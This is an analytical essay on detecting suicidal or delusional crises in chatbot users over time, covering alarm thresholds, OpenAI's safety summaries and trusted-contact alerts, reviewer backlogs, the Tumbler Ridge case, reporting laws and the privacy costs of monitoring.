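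The test also needs logs from people who had no episode. Some should be a random sample, to estimate how often the detector would raise false alarms for ordinary users. Others should be chosen because they are hard to classify, such as the logs of novelists, people who enjoy dark role-play, and people with stable long-term depression. All of one person's messages should go into either the training data or the test data. If they are in both, the detector may recognise that person's style and seem better than it is.

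About 60 episodes would be enough to estimate a sensitivity of around 80% to within 10 percentage points. At a rate of 0.07% a week, analysts would have to label about 86,000 user-weeks to find that many by random sampling. It is more practical to label many logs that a detector has flagged and a smaller random sample of those it has not, then weight the two groups to match the whole population. The unflagged sample is essential because the detector's misses are all among the unflagged logs. Without the weighting, precision looks too high, as it did in the full sample of 560 messages.

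Stamatis and colleagues use an approximation for rare false alarms, the rule of three. If n independent checks produce no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. Showing that fewer than 0.1% of unaffected users have a false alarm each week would therefore take 3,000 user-weeks without a false alarm. Those weeks should come from nearly 3,000 different people, because following 58 people for a year would provide far less independent evidence.

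Neither set of logs meets these requirements. Moore and colleagues have long histories, but only from people who reported harm. The Ash audit includes harmless conversations, but it sampled individual conversations rather than people's full histories. Neither study reports detection delays or false alarms per user-year. Moore and colleagues urge companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers through secure repositories, along with borderline cases in which worrying use led to no reported harm. The borderline cases would be especially useful here because they could show how often the early signs of an episode appear without one following.

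## When to act on an alarm

How sure an operator needs to be before acting on an alarm depends on what the response would do to people who aren't in trouble. Let p be the probability that the alarm is right, B the benefit of a response to someone in crisis, and C the harm it does to someone who isn't. The response does more good than harm when

pB > (1 − p)C

or, equivalently, when p is greater than C / (B + C). If a careful reply helps a person in crisis 100 times as much as it inconveniences anyone else, it is worth sending whenever p is above about 1%. If the benefit is ten times the harm, p has to exceed 9%, and if the two are equal, 50%. These ratios are judgements, and an operator has to make a separate one for each response.

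A response must also fit within the lead time, so a slower response needs an earlier alarm. The table applies this to an acute crisis lasting 4 hours and 36 minutes, the length of Zane Shamblin's last conversation with ChatGPT. The one hour for human review is OpenAI's target, and the other times are assumptions.

| Response | Time it takes | Latest useful alarm, from onset | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
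| More careful reply | Seconds | About 4.5 hours | Very low |
| Suggested break | Seconds | Better suited to problems that last days | Low |
| Crisis line | 15 minutes to reach a counsellor | About 4 hours 20 minutes | Low |
| Human review | 1 hour | About 3.5 hours | Low to moderate |
| Message to a parent or trusted contact | 2 hours, with review | About 2.5 hours | Moderate to high |
| Report to police | 3 hours, with review | About 1.5 hours | High |

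When risk builds over weeks, all of these responses can wait several days. The harder requirement is then being confident that the alarm is correct. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of unaffected users each week, only 11% of its alarms for suicidal planning would be correct, as calculated earlier. That is enough for the first three responses and perhaps for a review, but not for the last two.

### Careful replies, breaks and crisis lines

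The quickest response is to change what the chatbot writes next. It can withhold dangerous details, try to calm the conversation or point the user towards help. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, along with a real-time router for sensitive conversations. In a simulation by Weilnhammer and colleagues, one calmer reply improved the chatbot's later ones, which is some evidence that this helps, but no real person took part. A false alarm does little harm at this level. A novelist might get one overcautious answer about a scene, although a novelist who gets them every week may start to disguise what the book is about.

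Suggesting a break makes sense for someone who has been talking to a chatbot for most of the day, as Allan Brooks did. The idea came from OpenAI's research with MIT, which surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Safety researchers proposed nudging people to stop during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company adopted the proposal only months later, after reports of serious harm.

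The study did not test the effect of breaks. People who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more, in which case a reminder to take a break would address only a symptom. For a suicidal user, the reminder could also end the only conversation they are having that night, so an operator should check for risk flags before sending one.

One clear statement is enough to justify showing a crisis line number, even without a baseline or a long history. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that ChatGPT refers Americans to the 988 line, people in Britain to Samaritans, and others to a directory of helplines. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* is based on more than 4,000 prompts sent before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August 2026. It found that the new mode missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute's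 testers thought necessary. The institute belongs to the advocacy group Common Sense Media and gets some of its funding from AI companies.

A referral can also fail after the chatbot makes it. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Another message with the same advice would probably have added little. A system could count earlier referrals and treat them as a reason for a stronger response if the risk signals keep rising.

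### OpenAI's safety summaries

A careful reply depends on context that may be in another conversation. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a partial remedy called the safety summary, a short, temporary note that carries safety-relevant facts from one conversation to later ones. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the note when a conversation contains signs of serious risk. If a later conversation raises a related concern, ChatGPT can use the note to decide whether to refuse a request, calm the conversation or suggest help. Mental health experts advised on when to create a summary, how much history to include and how long ChatGPT should use it.

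OpenAI tested the changes on conversations written to resemble high-risk situations. It measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response, and reported these improvements:

| Type of test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The gains within one conversation come from broader changes to training, since a summary is mainly useful after the user opens another thread. The percentages are also hard to interpret without the starting rates. If "improved by 50%" means a relative gain, it could describe a rise in safe responses from 40% to 60%, which would remove a third of the unsafe responses, or from 60% to 90%, which would remove three quarters of them.

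In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. An average of 4.34 could mean that about two thirds of the summaries scored 4 and the rest 5, or that about one in six scored 1 and the rest 5. The second would be worse, because a false statement about someone's intentions would carry over into their later conversations.

OpenAI did not report how often the system fails to write a summary for someone at risk, how often it writes one for someone who isn't, or how long after the first warning sign the summary appears. Other detectors would be judged on these measures. OpenAI did find that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries in everyday chats. That is reassuring about typical users, but a small group such as crime novelists could fare much worse without noticeably changing the average.

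The system covers only acute risks of suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so a belief like Brooks's would not qualify by itself. The summaries also last for a limited time. A summary that expired after a few days would help with an acute phase but not with an escalation that takes months.

### Choosing the moment and the advice

In *Hanging in the Balance* (2025), Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil try to identify the moments when a counsellor's next reply could change how a conversation ends, which is a stricter criterion than risk alone. They worked with Crisis Text Line, an American service in which volunteers and other trained counsellors support people by text message.

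At each point where a counsellor is about to reply, one language model generates ten plausible replies. Another model then estimates, for each reply, the probability that the person in crisis will eventually abandon the conversation. The moment is pivotal if those estimates vary widely:

PIV = Var[P(outcome | conversation so far, possible reply)]

If all ten replies give a 60% chance of abandonment, the variance is zero and the choice of reply doesn't change the forecast. If five give 30% and five give 90%, the average is still 60%, but the variance is 0.09. A dangerous situation can therefore have a low score when nothing the counsellor could write would change the forecast.

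The researchers compared the most and least pivotal tenths of moments in 1,000 conversations. Counsellors took an average of 102.0 seconds to reply at the most pivotal moments and 94.5 seconds at the least pivotal, even though they didn't write longer replies. The forecasts also changed more after pivotal moments, improving in conversations that ended well and worsening in those that ended badly. Pivotal moments were more common when people expressed uncertainty about what to do, asked for advice or disclosed something significant.

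An operator could use this method to decide when a stronger model or a human supervisor should take over. Nguyen and colleagues suggest conversations with AI as a future application. Their forecaster was right 73% of the time on data where guessing would be right half the time. But they measured abandonment rather than safety, and someone who closes a chatbot to phone a friend has also abandoned the conversation. A chatbot operator would need to predict a different outcome, or the system would learn to keep people talking.

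The response to an alarm also has to continue after the crisis peaks. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from the chat histories of 22 people and ran 14,256 simulations, each with 60 sessions, using a chatbot that had a memory of earlier sessions. After session 30, they inserted a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety, except in control runs. In some runs the user never mentioned the crisis again. In others the user brought it up again while recovering, making no progress, or feeling both hopeful and hopeless.

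The chatbot's advice matched the user's readiness less well after a crisis than at the same stage of the control runs. Its main mistake was recommending things too early, most often when recovery had stalled. When users brought up the crisis again, it gave premature advice less often, but its advice lagged behind their readiness just as often. Harmful advice was rare, but the chatbot often failed to follow up or help plan the next step.

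One model played all the users and another played the chatbot, so the rates may not apply to ChatGPT. But they suggest that carrying information forward is not enough. Even if a safety summary correctly recorded last week's crisis, the chatbot could urge someone to contact a therapist before they were ready, or never ask how the appointment went.

### Parents and trusted contacts

Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. If automated checks and human reviewers find signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents by email, text message or push notification. Parents can't read the conversations.

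Adults can choose someone themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If an automated check later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation.
3. Trained reviewers look at the case. OpenAI aims to finish within an hour.
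4. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up and a suggestion to check in. The message includes no transcript.

The second step comes before the review, so a user can reach out without waiting for a reviewer, but can also stop writing or switch to another chatbot. The first step is harder to complete in time because a contact nominated during a crisis must accept before the feature offers any protection. The feature is therefore mainly for people who planned ahead.

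OpenAI justifies the feature with evidence that social connection protects against suicide, but its announcement doesn't report what happened to people whose contacts received a message. The people who need the feature most may be reluctant to sign up. In Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), the psychologist Vaile Wright says many people feel they can't turn to others because they would be a burden.

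The only test results are for alerts sent to parents. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports the Youth AI Safety Institute's findings, which OpenAI disputed. Not all 450 prompts necessarily called for an alert, so the total doesn't show how many the system missed. The difference between new and older accounts is more informative. The testers received no alerts from more than a dozen new accounts on which they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. The alerts came only from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

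The Youth AI Safety Institute infers that the alerts depend on accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is. With so few alerts, there are other possible explanations, such as a reviewer recognising a new account as a test. But if the inference is right, the system is set up to detect gradual escalation and would miss an acute crisis on a new account. Parents who receive no alert can't tell this, and may assume that their child is well.

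### Human reviewers and their backlog

A person at OpenAI checks the alarm before the company messages a parent or trusted contact or makes a report to police. OpenAI says its reviewers see the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and relevant patterns over time. They can dismiss the alarm, ban the account or pass the case on for deeper investigation.

This capacity is recent for psychological crises. Khaleej Times' reprint of Hill and Valentino-DeVries' article reports that during the wave of delusions in spring 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or distress. There would have been no obvious team to handle an alarm about Brooks.

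Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. This seems hard to reconcile with the one-hour target for trusted contacts, although the two may concern different teams or periods. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that other people also read users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. We can't infer from their number how many people are available to respond to a crisis.

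Review delays grow quickly as alarms approach the rate a team can handle. Suppose one reviewer takes five minutes per alarm on average, and so can handle 12 an hour. In a simple queueing model, where alarms arrive at random at an average rate of *a* per hour (*a* < 12) and review times are exponentially distributed, the average time from alarm to finished review is 1 / (12 − *a*) hours.

| Alarms an hour | Average time to a finished review | Share that take over an hour |
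|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 minutes | 2% |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 14% |
| 11 | 1 hour | 37% |
| 11.5 | 2 hours | 61% |
| 12 or more | Keeps growing | Approaches 100% |

At 11 alarms an hour, the reviewer meets a one-hour target on average but misses it for more than a third of users. A large team sharing one queue handles random peaks better, but it also falls steadily behind when alarms arrive faster than it can review them. Late-night crises make this worse if fewer reviewers are working then.

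Reviewing alarms by urgency helps more than reviewing them in the order they arrive. A statement that someone plans to die tonight should go to the front of the queue, while a slow rise in flags can wait until morning. Operators should report the slowest review times as well as the average, since people in acute danger have the least time to wait.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

Faster review would not have changed the outcome in the best-known case of an alarm that was not reported to police. Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia, described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for human review. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, says about a dozen employees discussed the messages. Some saw warnings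 of real violence and urged senior managers to contact Canadian police.

The managers decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but concluded that it had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules required for a report. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed eight people, six of them children, in the town of Tumbler Ridge, and then died at the scene. At least 25 others were wounded. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack. It discovered only after the attack that Van Rootselaar had also used a second account.

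The lead time was between 225 and 254 days, depending on the date in June. The detection delay was probably a matter of days at most, and reviewers had already read the messages, so a better burst detector or change-point test could hardly have improved on that. If anything failed, it was the decision about how to respond.

The rule's imminence requirement made early action difficult. An attack more than seven months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense, so the requirement tends to exclude the warnings that leave the most time to act. The ban also cut off the account on which OpenAI had seen the warning signs, and the company then failed to connect the second account to the first. A ban would be an even worse response to suicidal messages. PolitiFact notes that OpenAI's reply to the Raine suit cited terms that prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, but enforcing those terms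 with a ban would remove both the log and the chance to offer help.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases, and that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI can report them (O'Leary, 2026). Under the new criteria, the company would have reported the account. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

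Canada's government asked OpenAI for more. After Solomon met the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in March, Barrie 360 (2026) reported that Altman had agreed to provide a report on its systems for identifying high-risk users, and that Solomon would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine the company's model. Solomon also said that OpenAI would apply its new standards to cases it had flagged in the past, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this. Apart from any reports it produced, reviewing those cases would be valuable because it could show how many similar accounts the old rule had left unreported.

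### Whether companies should report users

Danielle Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (2026), written for a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues for a legal duty to report. Giansante points out that Canadian banks must report suspicious transactions and that health professionals have reporting obligations when a patient seriously threatens others. AI companies choose their own thresholds for reporting, and Giansante argues that if they face no penalty for staying silent, their incentives favour inaction.

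Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, opposes lower thresholds. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he warns that users could face police investigations or worse over what they write in private. The same logic would presumably extend to email, text messages and documents stored online. Geist would first require companies to publish their rules for escalating a case and how many reports they make each year. Techdirt's *OpenAI's answer to ChatGPT related suicide lawsuit* (2025) had similarly objected before the shooting that holding companies liable predictably leads to more surveillance and less privacy.

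The two sides disagree partly about what would happen after a report. In the inequality at the start, B is very large when a report might prevent eight deaths, so even a 1% chance that the alarm is right could justify some action. But C ranges from almost nothing, if an officer compares a name with existing records, to a possible death, if armed police arrive at the home of someone who was writing a thriller. Canadian banks send their reports to a financial intelligence agency, which analyses them before anything reaches the police. A similar step for chatbots would lower C, and Giansante mentions discussions about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone notifies the police.

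Geist's proposal would also help settle whether the threshold should be lower. OpenAI's reviewers presumably see many violent conversations that lead to nothing, and the case for a lower threshold depends on how many. If one in 50 accounts like Van Rootselaar's preceded an attack, not reporting them would be hard to defend. If the rate were one in a million, routine police visits would do far more harm than good. Independent researchers could use published counts of flagged, reviewed and reported accounts to begin estimating the rate, though the counts alone would not reveal it.

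The balance is different for suicidal users because the person at risk is also the person whose privacy is at stake. OpenAI reserves police referrals for an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The responses it describes for self-harm are crisis lines, advice to seek emergency help, and messages to parents or trusted contacts.

### What the law requires

Existing chatbot laws mostly require operators to respond rather than report. California's Senate Bill 243, as enacted in 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing suicidal content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service. At least every three hours, they must also remind any user they know is a minor to take a break. New York's law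 on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service.

An operator could comply with both referral rules by checking single messages. Neither rule requires a baseline, a record of earlier conversations or a call to anyone else. From July 2027, California operators must report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. The same total could come from a sensitive detector or from one that mistakenly refers people who aren't in crisis, such as novelists, and it excludes everyone the system missed.

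Canada did not require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour when Giansante wrote in May 2026. At the end of April, Solomon had urged caution, saying "Hard cases make bad laws" (Lethbridge News Now, 2026). The government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June. The bill's full title mentions a Digital Safety Act and a new Digital Safety Commission (Department of Justice Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026).

The bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and would put in place crisis intervention protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to paNOW's *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada said its effect would depend on the details. One important detail is whether the protocols must include reporting to police, and at what level of risk. Ridder's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026)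 quotes the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown, who wanted the government to do more about chatbots' excessive agreement with users. That would address a possible cause of delusions rather than the response to them.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Neither the laws nor OpenAI's published rules specify how much evidence is worth waiting for. Log C, which has two bad days after months of calm, illustrates how waiting can reduce the time left to prevent harm. The table uses the same flag times and Bayesian probabilities as before, again places the harm at 23:00 on Wednesday, and assumes each probability applies as soon as the flag arrives.

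| Act after | Time on Tuesday | Probability of a change | Unchanged users approached, per 100 | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 flags | 17:00 | 11% | 89 | 30 hours |
| 4 flags | 19:00 | 40% | 60 | 28 hours |
| 5 flags | 21:00 | 82% | 18 | 26 hours |
| 6 flags | 23:00 | 98% | 2 | 24 hours |

Waiting for the sixth flag delays action by six hours but spares 87 of every 100 users an unnecessary approach. A full day still remains, so the delay is worthwhile if the action is a message to a relative. The true number of people wrongly approached would be higher in every row, because a real change in someone's flags can come from a new novel as well as a crisis.

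If the harm had come at 22:00 on Tuesday, waiting for more flags would have been a terrible choice. The sixth flag would never have arrived, and the fifth would have left one hour, which a review could use up entirely. An operator doesn't know in advance which case it faces, but it can partly avoid the dilemma by starting the slow steps before the evidence is strong enough for the intrusive ones.

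In log C, the chatbot could become more careful at 17:00, after the third flag. At 19:00, the fourth flag could show the user a crisis line and start a human review. By 20:00, three hours before the sixth flag, a reviewer would have read the messages, which are better evidence than their number, and could contact someone. The drawback of starting review this early is that about 60 of every 100 people whose private conversations were read would be people whose behaviour had not changed.

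## What monitoring over time costs in privacy

Human review is only part of what monitoring costs in privacy. There are four separate costs, and a system can incur some of them without the others:

- Keeping data longer. A baseline needs weeks or months of history, so the operator has a reason to keep records that it might otherwise delete.
- Linking conversations. Someone may ask about work in one thread and write about despair in another, expecting the two to stay apart. A count of flags per user joins them.
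- Inferring a health condition. The system turns scattered remarks into an estimate that this person may be suicidal or delusional.
- Disclosing it. A reviewer, a parent, a trusted contact or the police learn of the estimate.

Showing a crisis line number after one explicit message requires only a momentary inference about the user. OpenAI's safety summaries also involve linking conversations and storing some information, although OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. Alerting a parent further discloses information about the user to another person.

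Users seem to think of privacy risks mainly as single events, such as a leak. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) found that participants did not appear to recognise that minor disclosures can become sensitive in aggregate. A detector that adds up weak signals works because minor disclosures can reveal more when combined.

### Whether analysis adds anything to what the provider holds

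A company that wants to monitor its users can argue that analysing logs it already holds doesn't reduce users' privacy, because the analysis gives it no new information and people lose privacy only when someone gains new information about them.

The first premise is true when a message arrives but becomes less reliable with time, because users delete messages. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao et al., 2026) surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Among those asked about a control for deleting conversations, 46% had already used one to remove emotionally sensitive chats. A company whose monitor needs a long history has a reason to resist such deletion.

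Outside parties can also seek stored logs through the courts. EFF, an American digital rights group, opposed a court order that made OpenAI preserve ChatGPT data, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) objects to the newspaper's demand for 20 million conversations. Neither dispute concerned mental health, but someone in a divorce or insurance case could similarly demand a record of when a user was flagged as suicidal.

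The second premise is mistaken because a company can hold text without knowing what it implies. Nobody at a company has read a typical user's 20,000 messages, and a program that reduces them to one risk estimate creates new information about that user. Kwesi and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred personal attributes from ordinary text with up to 85% accuracy, at a hundredth of the cost of human profilers. The estimate can also be false. The novelist in log D never told the company anything about being suicidal, so a record suggesting it would be new, false information.

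Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, once relied on something close to the third premise. Its Samaritans Radar service scanned Twitter for signs of distress, and the charity said that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), disagreed in a letter reproduced in full in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015). It said that an email from Samaritans about a tweet carries more weight than the tweet alone, and that few people would expect their tweets to trigger such an email. This reasoning, if correct, applies even more strongly to private chats.

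The argument works for checking one message at a time, because the chatbot has to process the message anyway to answer it, and a more careful answer reveals nothing to anyone else. The argument gets weaker as the system stores more information and shares it with more people.

### What each detector has to store

The detectors differ greatly in how much they need to remember about each user.

| Detector | Minimum record for each user |
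|---|---|
| Single-message check | Nothing |
| CUSUM | A running total and a baseline rate |
| Self-exciting model with exponential decay | One decaying value, the time of its last update and a background rate |
| Kleinberg's two-state model, run online | Two running costs, the time of the last flag and a base rate |
| Bayesian run-length method | A probability and a flag count for each possible run length |
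| Counts over several windows | The times of all flags in the longest window |
| Session clustering | The time of every message and a few features of each session |
| Model that reads the history | The text, or a summary of it |

The self-exciting model can be so economical because exponential decay lets a program combine all past flags into a single value:

new value = old value × e^(−β × time since the last flag) + 1

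If the influence of a flag halves every three hours, a value of 6 falls to about 0.02 after a day without flags, so almost nothing of the record remains. The CUSUM total fades more slowly. In log B it was 5.2 in week 7, and if the user had then gone back to 2.5 flags a week, the total would have taken about five weeks to return to zero.

A fixed baseline rate can be stored as a single number. Updating it from a period that ended two or three months ago requires keeping weekly counts for all the weeks since, but that is still only about a dozen numbers. Message times are much more revealing, because anyone who has them can work out when the user sleeps and which nights they stayed awake.

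If the operator keeps only small records, a reviewer who receives an alarm and a total of 5.2 can't tell whether the user is writing a novel or is in danger. The operator can discard old text and still detect a rise, but someone has to read recent text to judge what the rise means.

### Why one running number is sensitive

A CUSUM total is a statement about a person's mental state, even though it looks harmless beside a full transcript. When the test is set to detect a doubled flag rate, a total of 5 means that the recent flags are 32 times as probable at that rate as at the user's baseline. An employer or a hostile relative could draw a conclusion from the total alone, and would often be wrong.

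Samaritans Radar stored a count of flags against each monitored person's Twitter ID, along with the flagged tweets. The ICO concluded that the IDs were personal data and that some of the tweets were highly likely to include information about mental health, which the law treated as sensitive. The second finding concerned the tweets rather than the count, but it is hard to treat the count as less sensitive when its only purpose was to pick out people who may be suicidal.

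Encryption and access controls reduce the chance that an outsider obtains the number, but they don't change what it means to the people who are allowed to see it.

### Expiry dates and narrow purposes

An expiry date on stored data limits how much can be leaked or demanded. It barely affects detection of an acute crisis, because flags from last month add little information about what is happening now, but it can prevent detection of a slow rise. An operator who deleted everything after four weeks would have only the kind of recent baseline that kept CUSUM from ever raising an alarm in the example based on Adam Raine's alleged flags.

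Keeping some records longer than others avoids most of this loss. An operator could delete the text after a month but keep the baseline rate for a year. The user would lose a little privacy, but the detector could still find an escalation.

A narrow purpose means that the company may use the flags only for safety, not for advertising, model training or anything else. This limit doesn't delay live monitoring or cause it to miss cases. It does make detectors harder to test, since a proper test needs labelled logs from whole periods of people's lives. Moore and colleagues suggest that future classifiers could use larger datasets with safeguards against reconstructing or matching a participant's transcripts. A company's promise to limit its use of the flags also doesn't bind a court.

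### Processing on the user's device

A user's phone could store the running total and the baseline, and contact the company only when there is an alarm. The company would then learn nothing about the great majority of users. But many people use more than one device, and each device would have only part of the record.

Suppose the user of log C alternates between a phone and a laptop, so that each device records every other flag. With pooled records, the daily CUSUM test raises its alarm at 23:00 on Tuesday. With separate records and half the usual baseline on each, neither device reaches the limit of 5 until 21:00 on Wednesday, which cuts the lead time from 24 hours to two. Synchronising encrypted totals between the devices would restore most of the lead time but make the software more complicated.

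Users may not value the protection either. Kwesi and colleagues asked participants how various controls would affect their willingness to confide in a chatbot. Running the AI on their own device came last of nine controls, with odds of a higher rating a quarter of those for being able to delete conversations. Many participants didn't understand it: one took it for a way to continue a chat on another device, and another thought it concerned speed. Only 4% of those who saw this control had used it in emotional conversations. Participants were reacting to hypothetical products, so better explanations might change their responses.

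### Noise and aggregate analysis

Differential privacy adds random noise to a program's calculations to guarantee mathematically that changing one entry in the data barely affects the output. *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) applies this to CUSUM by adding noise to both the running total and the limit. Changing one day's data can then multiply the probability of an alarm on any given day by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

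The guarantee lengthens the detection delay. When false alarms are rare, the worst-case average delay is at most about

log γ / (h × I), with h = the smaller of ε/(2Δ) and 1

where γ is the average time between false alarms, I is the average evidence that each day provides after the change, and Δ is the largest difference that one day's data can make to the evidence. If ε is at least 2Δ, h equals 1 and the privacy costs almost nothing. Below that, halving ε doubles the bound.

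For a daily count of flags capped at six and a test for a doubled rate, Δ is 6 × ln 2, or about 4.2. Privacy therefore adds little delay only when ε is above 8.3, which is a weak guarantee. At ε = 1, the bound on the delay is about eight times the bound without noise, so a change that took one day to detect could take more than a week. The noise would typically be as large as 12 flags, compared with a limit of 5. Xie and Zhang leave open whether another method could do better under strong privacy.

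Adding the noise before the data reach the company gives more protection but can delay detection longer. In the setting that *Locally private online change point detection* (2021) analyses, the delay grows with the inverse square of the privacy parameter, so halving the parameter quadruples the delay.

Noise can hide any single day's flags. But an alarm about one person is meant to reveal a change in their behaviour, so a privacy guarantee strong enough to hide the whole episode would also hide the alarm.

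Differential privacy works far better for aggregate analysis than for finding individuals at risk. A company could count flags across millions of users, add a little noise and publish the result without exposing anyone. If the counts showed that a model update had made delusional talk more common, as may have happened in spring 2025, the company could withdraw the update. But nobody could use the counts to find out which users need help.

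### Consent in advance and the right to object

A person who is well can decide what should happen if they later fall ill, as with ChatGPT's trusted contact feature. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, human review takes place under the feature only after ChatGPT has told the user that it may notify the contact.

An opt-in feature misses everyone who doesn't sign up. If one user in ten nominated a contact and the detector found 80% of crises, the feature would reach 8% of people in crisis, assuming they sign up at the same rate as other users. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reports that setting it up may be difficult for someone already in crisis. A company could increase sign-ups with little effort by asking every new user once, while most of them are well, and could also ask then whether they agree to a longer baseline.

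Giving users the right to see and contest alarms would help with false ones. The novelist could explain the book once, and the system could then allow for dark scenes. Samaritans Radar never notified the people it monitored, so they had no such chance. But someone in crisis may dismiss a correct alarm, and waiting for an answer delays the response. The user can object afterwards if an alarm leads only to a more careful reply. If it would lead to a message to a relative, an objection should prompt a closer look rather than cancel the alarm.

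A visible list of alarms is also a risk because people other than the user may see it. Participants in the survey by Kwesi and colleagues worried about spouses, relatives and friends who might pick up their phone, and one mentioned victims of domestic violence who need to delete everything before a partner searches the device. For those victims, a page headed "safety alerts" would be worse than having no right of access.

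### What deletion does to a baseline

Deletion was the most popular control in the survey, and participants rated anonymous chats, which leave no saved history, about as highly. One participant called the anonymous option a "great feature for temporary spirals". If others use it the same way, the saved history will lack the messages most useful for detecting escalation. For example, if the user of log C spent both bad days in anonymous chats, a detector restricted to saved history would flag nothing on either day.

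Deletion can also cause false alarms. Suppose a user averages 2.5 flags a week and usually deletes half of the conversations that contain them, so the recorded baseline is 1.25. If the user then stops deleting conversations, the recorded rate doubles although nothing else has changed, and a weekly CUSUM test would raise an alarm in about eight weeks.

Keeping the counts after the text is deleted would solve both problems, but most people expect deletion to remove the counts too. Many participants already doubted that deletion removes the inferences drawn from their conversations, and about one in six thought that no control could really protect them. A more honest rule would be to delete the counts with the conversation, even though the baseline would be poorer, and still check each message in a temporary chat as it arrives. These checks would catch a plain statement of intent but miss a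 slow escalation.

### Whether people stop disclosing

Many people tell chatbots things because no person is listening. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) found that participants often shared what they would not tell another person, and points out that the confidentiality rules for licensed clinicians don't cover chatbots. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* reports that before she died, Sophie Rottenberg, 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Her case supports arguments both for and against monitoring, since monitoring might have brought her help or might have kept her from telling even the chatbot.

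Some users fear the consequences of monitoring. One participant in the survey by Kwesi and colleagues wrote that being too honest about their struggles could bring the police to the door. Al-Sibai, in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, describes the anger when OpenAI disclosed that it scans chats and may report threats against others. Yet *A Conditional Companion* (2026), based on the experiences of people with mental health disorders, found that they said little about privacy. People who haven't thought about monitoring can't have changed their behaviour because of it, but they may once they learn of it.

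None of these studies measured how many people stop disclosing, but the effect on detection can be calculated for any assumed number. If a detector finds 80% of the people in crisis who write about it, and monitoring causes one in five of those people to stop, the detector finds only 64% of the original group. The people who stop also lose any benefit they were getting from the conversation.

### Facebook's alerts and police checks

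Facebook tried large-scale suicide detection years before ChatGPT. In November 2017, it announced in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) that software would look for suicidal posts and live videos, and reported that first responders had made over 100 welfare checks in a month. Facebook (2018) reported more than 1,000 checks in total by the following September. Trained staff reviewed each case and contacted local authorities if they saw imminent danger. In late 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the effort had helped responders reach about 3,500 people in a year.

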